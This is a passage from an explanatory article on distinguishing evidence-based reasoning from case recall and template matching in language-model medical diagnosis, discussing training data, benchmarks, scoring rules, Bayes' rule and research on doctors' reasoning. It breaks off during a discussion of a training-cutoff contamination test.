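# Evidence Reasoning and Case Recognition in Language-Model Diagnosis: How to Tell Them Apart

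## Why a correct diagnosis leaves the method of reaching it unknown

Medical diagnosis is the inference of a disease from a patient's symptoms, history, examination and test results. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do a version of this. Someone types in a description of a patient, and the model returns the name of a disease, usually with an explanation. Researchers have tested these models on licensing-exam questions, published cases and hospital records, usually measuring how often they name the right disease. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025), a review of medical language models, distinguishes the outcome of reasoning, which is the conclusion, from the process that leads to it, and reports that the field mostly looks at the outcome. The process is harder to determine because several different processes can produce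 the same diagnosis.

### Four routes to one answer

A vignette is a short written description of a patient that serves as a test case. Here is an invented one:

> A 24-year-old woman has had abdominal pain for a day. It began around the navel and has moved to the lower right side. She has no appetite and a temperature of 38.1 °C, and pressing on the lower right abdomen hurts. A pregnancy test is negative, and an ultrasound of her uterus and ovaries is normal.

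The correct diagnosis is appendicitis, which a model might reach by weighing the findings. Pain that migrates like this, with fever and local tenderness, points to an inflamed appendix, but in a woman of this age an ectopic pregnancy (one growing outside the uterus) can also cause pain low on the right. The finding in the last sentence of the case all but rules that out. It is the deciding finding, the one that separates the correct diagnosis from its closest competitor. Evidence reasoning means reaching a diagnosis that depends on findings like this one and changes when they change.

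Alternatively, the vignette and its answer might have appeared on a web page that ended up in the model's training text. A few distinctive phrases could then be enough for the model to recall the answer. In this process, called case recall, the findings serve only to identify the case.

A model can match a patient to a case template even if that patient's case was not in its training data. Thousands of accounts of appendicitis describe a young person with fever and pain that shifts to the lower right abdomen. A model that has learned this cluster of features can diagnose appendicitis from it alone, in which case the pregnancy test has no effect on the diagnosis.

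Another possibility is that the model settled on appendicitis at the second sentence and kept it. Doctors use "anchoring" for giving too much weight to the first information, and "premature closure" for committing to a diagnosis before the evidence is sufficient. Here the first guess was right, so nothing later in the vignette would have exposed the habit. If the text had opened with a kidney stone that the woman passed last year, the model could have answered "kidney stone" from the same findings.

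Asking the model why it chose appendicitis doesn't show how it reached that diagnosis. Whether it reasoned from the evidence or recognized a familiar case, it can write a fluent paragraph that mentions the negative pregnancy test, because good explanations of appendicitis in young women mention it. The paragraph may be a post-hoc explanation, one that justifies the answer but didn't help produce it.

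### What the training text contains

All four routes are possible because of how developers build these models. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the main stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

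Suppose the training text is a case report whose next words are "acute appendicitis". The adjustment strengthens whatever in the model made those words more likely, which could be traces of this same passage, a familiar cluster of findings, or a computation that combines the findings. The procedure scores only the words, so it does not distinguish between these sources. "Remembering" is a loose term here, because the training text survives only as changes to the parameters and the model has no file of cases to consult.

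Developers include medical text in training data because a model can't otherwise learn much medicine. Kandpal and colleagues' openly licensed collection contains articles from PubMed Central (the US National Library of Medicine's free archive), open textbooks, and question-and-answer datasets. Biomedical papers and abstracts make up about 17% of the text in one general-purpose training set, according to the review *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025). *Teaching LLMs How to Learn with Contextual Fine-Tuning* (2025) added 29 textbooks to a medical training set because textbooks define and explain things in an order suited to teaching.

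Privacy law prevents hospitals from publishing their patients' records, so Touchent, Godey and de la Clergerie (2025), in *Biomed-Enriched*, extracted about 2 million paragraphs of clinical cases from 4.5 million PubMed Central articles as a public substitute. One version of their training mix included ten copies of every article that contained a case. This repetition is a sensible way to teach a model how patients are described, but it also gives the model ten chances to memorize each particular case.

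Developers often include exam questions in training data deliberately. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists 9,275 questions in the style of the US licensing exam and 182,806 from Indian medical entrance exams among the training data for its medical models. Google tested those models on separate questions from the same sources, which is normal practice. This keeps a model from recalling the exact question but does much less to keep it from relying on familiar templates, since the test questions follow the same conventions as the training ones.

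A model can also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text produced before or with its answer. Sim and Chen describe it as breaking a problem into intermediate steps, some of which may be wrong. Developers have since trained "reasoning models", beginning with OpenAI's o1 series, to write long chains of thought routinely. These chains often improve accuracy, but they are themselves generated text, so researchers have to test whether they match the process that produced the diagnosis.

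### Exams, case conferences and patient records

The test material limits which methods of reaching a diagnosis a researcher can rule out. The best-known set of multiple-choice exam questions, MedQA, draws on licensing exams from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. *Clinical-R1* (2025) puts its English portion at 12,723 questions with four options each. Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest kind of test material, and a computer can mark them instantly. But with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and the correct diagnosis is always listed, so a model could simply recognise it.

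The strongest models also have little room left to improve on easier exams. In April 2026 the top score on Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) leaderboard was 96.5%, by o1, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, reports that an older suite of this type has mostly saturated because it largely tests knowledge recall. Harder exams still separate the models. The 61 models in that study, many of them small, averaged about 24% on the expert-level set MedXpertQA.

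Published case conferences are closer to the doctor's task, because a physician works through a difficult case before colleagues and the confirmed diagnosis comes at the end. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid for complex medical cases*, Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024) gave 75 consecutive cases from Massachusetts General Hospital to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both now long out of date. GPT-4 put the correct diagnosis first in 22% of cases and among its first three in 42%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 20% and 24%. The models had no list of options to choose from, so lucky guesses are rare. But the answers are in print, so the models could have recalled the cases.

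Real patient records are the best protection against recall because they are private. Brodeur and colleagues used 76 emergency department cases in a 2026 study that the clinical reference service epocrates summarised. However, researchers who use such records cannot choose in advance which findings a patient will have.

### Twenty-one models on twenty-nine cases

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), which drew wide press coverage that April, shows how much a correct final answer or a scoring rule can obscure. The study tested 21 models on 29 teaching vignettes from the MSD Manual, a standard medical reference. The models ranged from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o to GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and newer releases have since overtaken them.

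Each vignette has several stages. Early on, the model gives a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the findings so far. It then answers questions about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment, with all the earlier text still available. The researchers ran every case three times with web search and optional reasoning settings turned off, and medical students marked the responses against the manual's answer key.

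*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, an announcement from the study authors' institution, Mass General Brigham, reports that all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, yet all of them failed to produce an appropriate differential, the list of candidate diagnoses, more than 80% of the time. One reason for the gap is that the study gave models the information for the next stage even when they failed the differential, so their final diagnoses never had to rest on a sound list.

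The other reason is how the answers were marked. On these "select all that apply" questions, a model earned full credit only if it named every correct option and no incorrect one. The "failure rate" is the share of questions on which it did not earn full credit, so one omission or one extra disease counts as a failure. Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models* compares this strict measure with the partial-credit one, and the comparison suggests that the two publicised figures come from different measures.

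| How the answers are scored | Final diagnosis | Differential diagnosis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As publicised | over 90% correct | under 20% fully correct | about 70 points |
| All-or-nothing at both stages | over 60% | under 20% | over 40 points |
| Partial credit at both stages | about 85–95% | about 75% | about 21 points |

The 21-point difference comes from Rao and colleagues' regression, in which final-diagnosis questions score 13 points above a common reference and differential questions score 8 points below it. So giving both stages partial credit removes around 50 of the 70 points.

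The strict rule is harsh because errors on individual options add up. Suppose a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently. It gets all six right with probability 0.75⁶, or about 18%, so it fails 82% of the time. At 93% per option, it gets all six right with probability 0.93⁶, or about 65%. An 18-point difference in accuracy per option therefore produces a 47-point difference in how often the model gets full marks. Actual questions vary in length and errors aren't independent, but the effect is roughly the right size.

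The gap that remains is probably real. *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (Rao, Pang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of cases from the same manual, gave a point for each correct decision, and the January 2023 version of ChatGPT still scored lower on differentials (60.3%) than on final diagnoses (76.9%). The reason for the gap is less clear. The 2026 study concludes that models settle too early on a single answer, but its score can't establish this, because it penalises a list that is too long as well as one that is too short. Differential questions also come before the laboratory results, when anyone would know less. When Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues asked for differentials outright, GPT-4 listed about 15 diseases per case and GPT-3.5 listed 30, compared with about 17 for the physicians, so those models at least were not short of alternatives. There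 is also no figure for how often doctors would fail under the strict rule, because the 2026 study did not set out to compare models with clinicians.

Rao and colleagues also proposed a summary measure, PrIME-LLM, which is meant to reward balanced ability. It plots a model's accuracy in five domains (differential diagnosis, testing, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous questions) on the five axes of a radar chart, joins the points, and divides the area of the resulting polygon by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies in order around the chart are a₁ to a₅, the geometry gives

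PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5.

PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. A model with the same accuracy *a* in every domain scores *a*², so a score of 0.77 corresponds to 88% accuracy throughout, not 77%. Squaring also accounts for most of the wider spread cited as an advantage of the measure, since it turns overall accuracies of 0.81 to 0.90 into 0.66 to 0.81. Uneven accuracy across domains lowers the score only slightly. A model with 95% in four domains and 50% in the fifth averages 86% and scores 0.73, while one with 86% everywhere scores 0.74. As these calculations suggest, PrIME-LLM ranks the models almost exactly as plain accuracy does (a rank correlation of 0.98).

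None of these scores shows whether a model reached a correct final diagnosis by reasoning from the evidence or by recalling the case, and recall is a serious possibility with these vignettes. Of the 36 cases in the 2023 study, 34 were already online by September 2021. Marc Succi, the senior author of both studies, said in Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) that the 2026 study used the same set of questions. The 2026 paper acknowledges that earlier exposure can't be ruled out, and the general practitioner Susana Manso García raised the same concern in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026). Outsiders can rarely check whether a model was trained on the cases, because most commercial developers don't publish their training text.

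### Where the routes part

How a model reaches a diagnosis matters in practice mainly because patients can differ from the vignettes. Suppose only the last sentence of the invented case changes, so that the pregnancy test is positive and the scan shows an empty uterus and a mass beside the right ovary. The likely diagnosis is then an ectopic pregnancy, which can rupture and bleed fatally. A model that weighs the findings changes its answer, but one that recalls the original case, matches the template or keeps its first guess may well still answer "appendicitis".

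Teaching cases rarely put a model in this position. The 2023 study describes the MSD vignettes as classic presentations and cautions that atypical ones may bring out different biases. In that study, ChatGPT did best on a young man with testicular cancer (83.8%) and worst on a 31-year-old woman whose recurrent headaches came from a pheochromocytoma, a rare adrenal tumour (55.9%). The study suggests a link with how common the disease is, but two cases out of 36 are weak evidence. In *Are artificial intelligence large language models a reliable tool*, Pugliese, Maccari and colleagues tested early chatbots on one unusual patient with a severe ear canal infection and found that they drew conclusions for the most obvious scenario. One patient and old models are limited evidence, but a model that matched cases to a template would make this error.

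The size of the danger depends on how many patients are atypical. Imagine a test of 100 vignettes, 95 typical and 5 atypical. One model works purely from templates and gets every typical case right and every atypical one wrong. Another weighs the findings and is right 95% of the time on both kinds. Both have an expected score of 95. In a clinic where 30% of patients are atypical, the first model's accuracy falls to 70% and the second's stays at 95%. Adding more vignettes in the same proportions would only estimate the same tied score more precisely. To separate the two models, the test needs cases on which they would give different answers.

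## What counts as reasoning from the evidence

Researchers need a definition of weighing findings before they can choose cases that distinguish a model that weighs findings from one that matches templates. Ramachandran, McCoy and colleagues (2025), who built a benchmark called ER-REASON, observe that existing medical benchmarks often leave "clinical reasoning" without a clear definition. Sim and Chen define reasoning as drawing conclusions from available information, but this would also cover recalling a published case from a distinctive phrase, since the phrase is available information.

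A more useful definition specifies what happens to the diagnosis when the case changes. A model reasons from the evidence, over some range of cases, to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. The diagnosis changes when a deciding finding changes.
2. The diagnosis stays put when an irrelevant detail changes.
3. The diagnosis does not depend on the order in which a fixed set of findings appears.
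4. Confidence in the diagnosis shifts in proportion to the strength of new evidence.

Anyone who can edit a vignette and read the answer can test these conditions, even on a commercial model whose workings are secret. For the young woman with abdominal pain, adding a positive pregnancy test and a mass beside the ovary should change the diagnosis, but changing her job from teacher to accountant should not.

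To test whether a model responds to the findings that decide a diagnosis, researchers often use counterfactual pairs, two versions of a vignette that differ only in an edit chosen to change the correct diagnosis. Such pairs need irrelevant edits as a control, because a model that switched between its two leading diagnoses after any edit would also appear to respond to those findings. *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models* describes one way to make irrelevant edits, by inserting "red herrings", sentences with no medical significance. Ordinary exam questions rarely test whether a model can ignore irrelevant information. According to the same paper, MedQA contains only medically relevant sentences, whereas less than 20% of the words in a real medical conversation are medically significant.

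The condition about order applies only to the order in which the text presents the findings. Pain that starts at the navel and moves to the lower right abdomen is evidence of appendicitis, and reversing that movement would describe a different case. A fair test therefore reorders the sentences without changing the chronology of the illness.

### How far a finding should move a diagnosis

All four conditions follow from Bayes' rule, which Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis*, call the standard rule for updating a diagnosis on imperfect information. The version that compares two diseases is the easiest to use. The odds of disease A against disease B are the probability of A divided by the probability of B. When a new finding arrives,

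new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding in patients with A divided by its probability in patients with B.

Suppose a patient has fever, cough, breathlessness and sharp chest pain when breathing in. Pneumonia is the most likely cause, but a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in an artery of the lung) is possible. If one of the two is responsible and the odds of embolism against pneumonia are 1 to 4, the probability of embolism is 20%. The doctor then notices that one calf is swollen. Suppose this happens in 30% of patients with an embolism and 3% of patients with pneumonia. The likelihood ratio is 30/3 = 10, so the new odds are 1/4 × 10, or 2.5 to 1, and the probability of embolism rises to 2.5/3.5, about 71%.

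Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 people like this one, 200 have an embolism and 800 have pneumonia. Sixty of the 200 have a swollen calf, and so do 24 of the 800. Embolism therefore accounts for 60 of the 84 swollen calves, or 71%. (All these numbers are invented.)

A model that counts matches with templates would answer "pneumonia" for the same patient both before and after the doctor looks at the leg. Its pneumonia template lists fever, cough, breathlessness and chest pain, and the patient has all four. Its embolism template lists breathlessness, chest pain, coughing up blood and a swollen calf. The patient has two of these at first and three once the doctor has seen the swollen calf.

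A different template matcher might switch its answer to embolism whenever the patient has a swollen calf. It would be right in this case, so a single counterfactual pair would not expose it, but changing the starting odds would. If the patient arrives during a pneumonia outbreak and the odds of embolism start at 1 to 40, the swollen calf raises them only to 1 to 4. Pneumonia remains the better answer, but the matcher would still switch to embolism.

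| Method | Before the calf finding | After it | After it, during the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing the evidence | Pneumonia (embolism 20%) | Embolism (71%) | Pneumonia (embolism 20%) |
| Counting template matches | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Treating a swollen calf as the mark of embolism | Pneumonia | Embolism | Embolism |

Elstein and Schwarz write that doctors also make the mistake of judging a disease's probability by how closely the case resembles it, while neglecting how common the disease is.

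The other conditions come out of the same formula. An irrelevant detail is equally common in both diseases, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were. Order drops out because multiplication gives the same product in any order. If a further finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, the odds end at 1/4 × 10 × 0.5 = 1.25 whichever finding comes first. (When two findings overlap, as a swollen calf and a clot on a leg scan do, the second ratio has to allow for the first, but the total still doesn't depend on the order.)

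A finding counts as deciding only if it raises the odds of a diagnosis above even. That takes a likelihood ratio above 4 when the prior odds are 1 to 4, and above 40 when they are 1 to 40. The swollen calf is therefore deciding in the ordinary case but not in the outbreak case, so someone writing counterfactual pairs has to check each edit against the rest of the vignette.

Proportion is the hardest condition to test, because a model that names a single disease shows only whether it considers that disease more likely than not. Researchers can ask for probabilities, or use the script concordance test from medical education, which asks how far a new finding strengthens or weakens a hypothesis. They also have to separate belief from caution. Elstein and Schwarz note that clinicians tend to overestimate the probability of serious but treatable diseases because they would hate to miss one. A model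 that answers "embolism" when the probability is 20% might be making that error, or it might be naming the disease to rule out first.

### Doctors recognise patterns too

It seems odd to mark a model down for diagnosing by recognising patterns if expert doctors do the same. Past research on doctors gives this objection a good deal of support.

In the 1970s, groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University observed clinicians and students with standardised patients (people trained to present a set case). Participants thought aloud at Michigan State and reviewed a videotape afterwards at McMaster. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) recounts that both groups described the process as "hypothetico-deductive", meaning that the clinician forms several hypotheses within minutes, then gathers data to rule each one in or out. Students and experts both used this process, which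 resembles evidence reasoning, but the experts had better hypotheses, and the accuracy of those early hypotheses strongly predicted the final conclusion. Success on one problem barely predicted success on another, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3, which suggested that expertise lay in knowing particular diseases and not in a general reasoning skill.

The early hypotheses may come from recognition. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, a history of a dispute in medical teaching, quotes the evaluation researcher Christine McGuire, who objected in 1985 that ideas which "pop" into a clinician's head look more like matches to a template than genuine hypotheses. Arthur Elstein, who is closely associated with the hypothetico-deductive account, later moved toward this view. He and Schwarz think experienced physicians probably use deliberate hypothesis testing only for difficult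 cases.

Henk Schmidt, Geoffrey Norman and Henny Boshuizen proposed in 1990 that doctors' knowledge changes form as they gain experience. In Norman's summary, students begin with the mechanisms of disease, then acquire "illness scripts", and finally add memories of individual patients. An illness script is the closest human counterpart of a case template. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* divides it into the enabling conditions that make the disease more or less likely, the fault in the body, and the consequences. For a pulmonary embolism, these could be recent surgery, a clot in a lung artery, and breathlessness with chest pain.

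Experts still know the mechanisms, but they group many steps under one concept. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, describe a study of a patient with a heart-valve infection. Students traced the illness step by step from a contaminated syringe to each symptom, while experts used the single concept "sepsis" in place of much of that chain.

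Dual-process theories divide diagnosis between two kinds of thinking. Type 1, which is fast, associative and largely unconscious, produces the hypothesis, and Type 2, which is slow and deliberate, checks it. Type 1 can work well despite its speed. Schmidt and Mamede cite studies in which radiologists detected abnormalities in medical images with about 70% accuracy in a fifth of a second.

Recognition is also associated with diagnostic success. In one study that Norman reviews, clinicians who used pattern recognition had ten times the success of those who tested hypotheses. That figure probably overstates the benefit of recognition, because people recognise the cases they find easy, and Norman warns that the study can't separate cause from effect. Experiments show much smaller differences. Students told to use pattern recognition on skin diseases did as well as students told to identify the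 features carefully, and a group that began with recognition and then checked systematically did about 10% better.

### When recognition responds to the findings

A diagnosis reached by recognition can meet the four conditions, because they concern what the diagnosis depends on, not whether a doctor or a model reached it by calculation or at a glance. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* describes people comparing the features a script predicts with the features present until one script fits well enough. A doctor whose script for appendicitis in young women includes a negative pregnancy test will notice the mismatch when the test is positive, and will change the diagnosis because of that result, without calculating anything.

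This reply works only if the deciding findings control the match, and in doctors they sometimes don't. Norman describes an experiment on electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity). In the learning phase, half the trainee doctors saw a heart attack in a 55-year-old banker, and the other half saw the same condition in an 80-year-old woman. Later, everyone saw a tracing from a 55-year-old banker whose correct diagnosis was left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. The researchers had chosen tracings with two probable diagnoses. Across such cases, accuracy was 46% when the patient's details did not match the misleading earlier example and 23% when they did. The patient's age, sex and occupation had no bearing on the diagnosis, so the doctors misled by one remembered patient failed the irrelevant-detail condition.

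Other evidence suggests that better knowledge can prevent such errors. Schmidt and Mamede report a trial in which doctors learned the features that distinguish similar-looking diseases and afterwards resisted bias. But courses on the reasoning process itself, including cognitive bias, had little or no effect on diagnostic performance wherever researchers measured it. Both results fit the idea that recognition is sound when it rests on the right findings. Researchers therefore have to check which findings it rests on, because a confident match looks the same from outside whether it is to the banker or to the tracing.

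Doctors also fall short on the remaining conditions. Elstein and Schwarz report that clinicians revise their probabilities less than Bayes' rule implies and give later information more weight than earlier information. Probably only a minority use the rule in daily practice. But Elstein and Schwarz add that nobody has established how common these errors are, and that expert reasoning is very likely right in most cases. *Clinical Reasoning*, an overview of the field, separates descriptive research on what physicians do from prescriptive research on what an ideal reasoner would do. The four conditions are prescriptive, so a model that breaks one has made an error, though a good doctor might make the same one.

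Norman accepts that a correct answer doesn't reveal the process behind it. He argues that because many processes lead to the right diagnosis, examiners should stop scrutinising the process and count correct answers over many short problems. This is sensible for doctors, provided the problems resemble the patients they will see. It is riskier for language models, because their test cases may be in their training text and may include far fewer atypical patients than a clinic does.

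### A template for every patient

A harder objection is that memory and calculation can produce the same answers. Norman remarks that someone who has memorised the answer to 14 × 14 doesn't need the rules of multiplication. By extension, someone who has memorised every product up to 20 × 20 will give the same answers within that range as someone who multiplies. A question outside the range, such as 23 × 17, might tell them apart.

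Diagnosis could work the same way. A model could have one template for a young woman with lower abdominal pain and a negative pregnancy test, another for the same woman with a positive test, and so on for every combination of findings. It would change its diagnosis whenever a deciding finding changed and keep it when only irrelevant details changed. If each template also stored a probability, the model would even revise its confidence by the right amount. Such a model would pass every behavioural test built from those findings.

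Counting the possible combinations of findings can partly distinguish reasoning from recall. Ten findings that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, twenty make more than a million, and forty make more than a trillion. Norman cites an estimate that a chess master remembers about 50,000 positions. A model that does well on many combinations it has never seen can't be looking each one up, so it must be combining findings somehow.

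But a template doesn't have to match exactly. Suppose it starts with a score for how common the disease is and then adds or subtracts points for each finding. Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into the same procedure:

log of new odds = log of old odds + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + …

where each LR is the likelihood ratio of one finding. If the points equal these logarithms, and the findings are independent of one another within each disease, then matching the template and applying Bayes' rule are the same calculation. Some researchers have described human experts in roughly these terms, according to Norman, as people who combine stored probabilities of each symptom in each disease. So there is a continuum from the crude matcher that counts four out of four to a full weighing of the evidence, and a model could sit anywhere along it.

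Methods along the continuum differ in the range of cases they answer well. A template that gives each finding a fixed score fails when findings interact. The lack of a recent period is important in a 24-year-old with abdominal pain but irrelevant in a 70-year-old, so a template with one score for "no recent period" will be wrong for one of them. Finer templates fix that failure but still fail on cases further from those they were built for.

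The objection therefore holds against any general claim that a model "reasons" if the only support is the model's answers, but not against a claim limited to a stated range of cases. For instance, an experiment could show that a particular model changed its diagnosis correctly in 90% of vignettes about adults with chest pain when researchers altered one finding at a time. For patients within that range, it makes no practical difference whether the model used a very large set of templates or something more like Bayes' rule. The result is weak evidence about patients outside the range, which testers can extend only by trying rarer combinations of findings.

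### Sorting cases by the reasoning they demand

Another approach is to label each case with the kind of reasoning it needs and compare a model's scores across the labels. Two studies published in 2026 did this, and both show how hard it is to infer from a case's label how the model reasoned.

Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, had physicians write 180 vignettes in 16 specialties, each with an expected diagnosis and a line of reasoning leading to it. They gave every vignette one predominant type:

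- Case recognition (57 vignettes) relies on a familiar pattern or a remembered case.
- Forward chaining (55) moves step by step from the findings to a diagnosis by applying medical rules.
- Hypothetico-deductive reasoning (37) proposes diagnoses and tests them.
- Probabilistic reasoning (17) combines the prevalence of diseases with likelihood ratios.
- Algorithmic reasoning (14) excludes diagnoses one at a time through yes-or-no steps.

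Two physicians marked each response out of 18, 3 for the diagnosis and 15 for the written reasoning. The team ran GPT-4-Turbo, Llama-3.1-405B and the small medical model BioMistral-7B in August and September 2024, and o3 and DeepSeek-R1 in July 2025. All five models are now old. The table shows the share of ratings that were full marks on the English vignettes. It omits BioMistral-7B, which almost never received full marks.

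| Physicians' label | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case recognition | 54% | 34% | 38% | 36% |
| Forward chaining | 55% | 21% | 31% | 23% |
| Hypothetico-deductive | 61% | 30% | 35% | 36% |
| Probabilistic | 71% | 29% | 38% | 35% |
| Algorithmic | 75% | 29% | 43% | 25% |

If the models mainly recognised cases, they might be expected to do best on the case-recognition vignettes. Only DeepSeek-R1 clearly did, and o3 did worst there. This is poor evidence that o3 reasoned, because the labels describe how a physician solved each vignette, and a model may have solved it another way. For example, a model could recognise a "probabilistic" vignette because it looks familiar. The last two groups are also small, and the two physicians agreed only weakly about o3's scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement).

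The study was designed to compare English with French, but it also tests the irrelevant-detail condition because translation doesn't change the clinical findings. Llama-3.1-405B was the only model whose diagnoses were significantly better in English, with full marks for the diagnosis in 68% of ratings against 63% in French. For o3, the figure was 86% in both languages, but equal averages can result from changes that cancel out. On the full 18-point score, o3 did better in English on 65 vignettes and better in French on 62, with 53 ties. Some of these differences are surely noise from the marking and from running each prompt only once, so the number of diagnoses that changed with the language is unknown.

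Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, tested 77 models on deliberately difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted 150 questions by which of three classical types of inference they required. Abduction infers the likeliest explanation of some observations, deduction applies a general rule to a particular case, and induction derives a general rule from particular observations. Fifty questions required abduction followed by deduction, as when a doctor must work out an unstated diagnosis before choosing a treatment. Another 25 required abduction alone, 25 deduction alone and 50 induction. Two professional linguists labelled the questions again and agreed well with the original labels (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

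Only o3 scored above 50% in three of the four groups, and every model struggled with induction. Merenda and colleagues conclude that inductive reasoning is where language models are weakest. Their design supports that conclusion only weakly, because all 50 induction questions came from one source, PubMedQA, which asks for a yes, no or maybe about a research abstract. The models could have struggled with PubMedQA rather than with induction in general.

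The choice of questions also lowered the scores. Most came from a collection limited to questions that fewer than half of the tested systems had answered correctly. On its PubMedQA portion, o3 scored 23%, below the 30% that random choice achieved. A model can score below chance on such questions without being worse than chance at the underlying task, because the filter keeps questions on which models tend to make the same mistake. On the collection's MedBullets portion, which has licensing-style questions, o3 scored 71%, against 17% for random choice. On MedARC-QA, a separate set designed to catch models that default to familiar answers, o3 scored 68% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 78%, against 23% for random choice.

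The labels are less settled than the agreement figure suggests. Sim and Chen's examples of induction include a patient with raised pressure in the skull, blurred vision, nausea and a clear scan, who "probably has an ischaemic stroke". In their guidelines, Merenda and colleagues instead classify a question asking for the most likely diagnosis as abduction.

Individual mistakes can be more informative than the totals. Merenda and colleagues print several of o3's, including one about a 57-year-old man with a very high white cell count and 35% blasts (immature cells). o3 answered acute myelogenous leukaemia, on the grounds that 20% blasts or more means an acute leukaemia. The answer key gives chronic myelogenous leukaemia in its final "blast" phase, which also raises blasts above 20%. The vignette mentions no earlier chronic leukaemia or genetic test, so arguably nothing in it decides between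 the two diagnoses, and the error is only weak evidence that o3 ignored the findings.

Another mistake looks more like template matching. A man arrives confused and in shock, with a dark purple rash, two days after a doctor packed his nose to stop a nosebleed. The packing suggests toxic shock syndrome, a reaction to bacterial toxins, and the answer key gives the antibiotic clindamycin. o3 chose penicillin for meningococcal infection, calling the rash "classic", and its explanation does not mention the packing. It may have overlooked the packing, or considered it and given it too little weight. Running the same case without the packing would help distinguish these possibilities. If o3 were just as confident of meningococcal infection, the packing probably played no part in its original answer.

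## Remembering the particular case

A correct diagnosis is poor evidence that a model weighed the findings if the model trained on that case. A model can recall a case from one identifying detail, such as an unusual occupation or an exact laboratory value. Training on a case report can also lead the model to associate an odd combination of findings with a diagnosis, even if it can't reproduce any sentence of the report.

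### How a case reaches the training data

A model can learn a case most directly from the report itself, which may be in an open archive that developers copy in bulk. The New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) restricts its case conferences to subscribers, but the answers also spread when doctors discuss well-known cases in blogs, lectures and later papers, as do researchers who test language models on them. A table in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), a preprint about OpenAI's o1 models, lists three NEJM case numbers next to their final diagnoses. Another table reprints part of the discussion of a fourth case, including the patient's laboratory values, beside a model's answer that names tumour-induced osteomalacia, a softening of the bones. The preprint appeared too late to affect the models it tested, but models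 trained since then could have learned from it.

Paraphrases make cases harder to remove from the training text. Researchers often turn case reports into exam questions, and publishing the questions puts a second version of each case online with the answer attached. A developer who searched the training text for the original wording would miss the second version.

Outsiders usually can't search the training text at all, so they look for signs of recall in how a model performs.

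### OpenAI's o1 on 143 published cases

The final version of the preprint, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science* that April, after newer models had replaced the o1 series. In the largest experiment, o1-preview produced a differential diagnosis for each of 143 NEJM case conferences from 2021 to September 2024. Two physicians graded every list from 0 to 5 on the Bond score, where 5 means the list contains the exact diagnosis.

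o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. On 70 of the cases, it listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4 in an earlier study.

The Bond score gives full marks wherever in the list the diagnosis appears. In one 2021 case, o1-preview named cutaneous anthrax as the most likely diagnosis and put the correct one, an infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, third out of seven. The graders gave it a 5. In a letter to Science, allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that this rewards long lists, since the prompt set no limit on length. On 101 of the cases, the letter points out, o1-preview's accuracy rose from 66.3% for its first diagnosis to 81.2% for its first ten. (The 66.3% probably comes from a different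 scoring method than the 52%. Otherwise o1-preview would have been right first time on 67 of these 101 cases and only about 7 of the other 42.)

The objection is right about the score. A model can earn full marks by including a disease that fits loosely, even if it gave no weight to the deciding finding. A long list can be good practice in a difficult case, because the doctor can use it to decide what to test for, but the 52% better shows whether o1-preview could pick out the answer.

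A model that remembered the diagnosis would presumably put it first, so simple recall is an unlikely explanation for the 38 or so cases in which the correct diagnosis appeared lower. Simple recall remains possible for the 74 or so cases in which the correct diagnosis came first.

### What the cutoff test could detect

A model's training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered its training data. The main training text for OpenAI's o1-preview ended in October 2023, so the model should not have been able to recall cases published later. If recall were raising the model's score, the model should do better on the older cases. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of cases from before the cutoff and 73.5% of those from after it, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.59).

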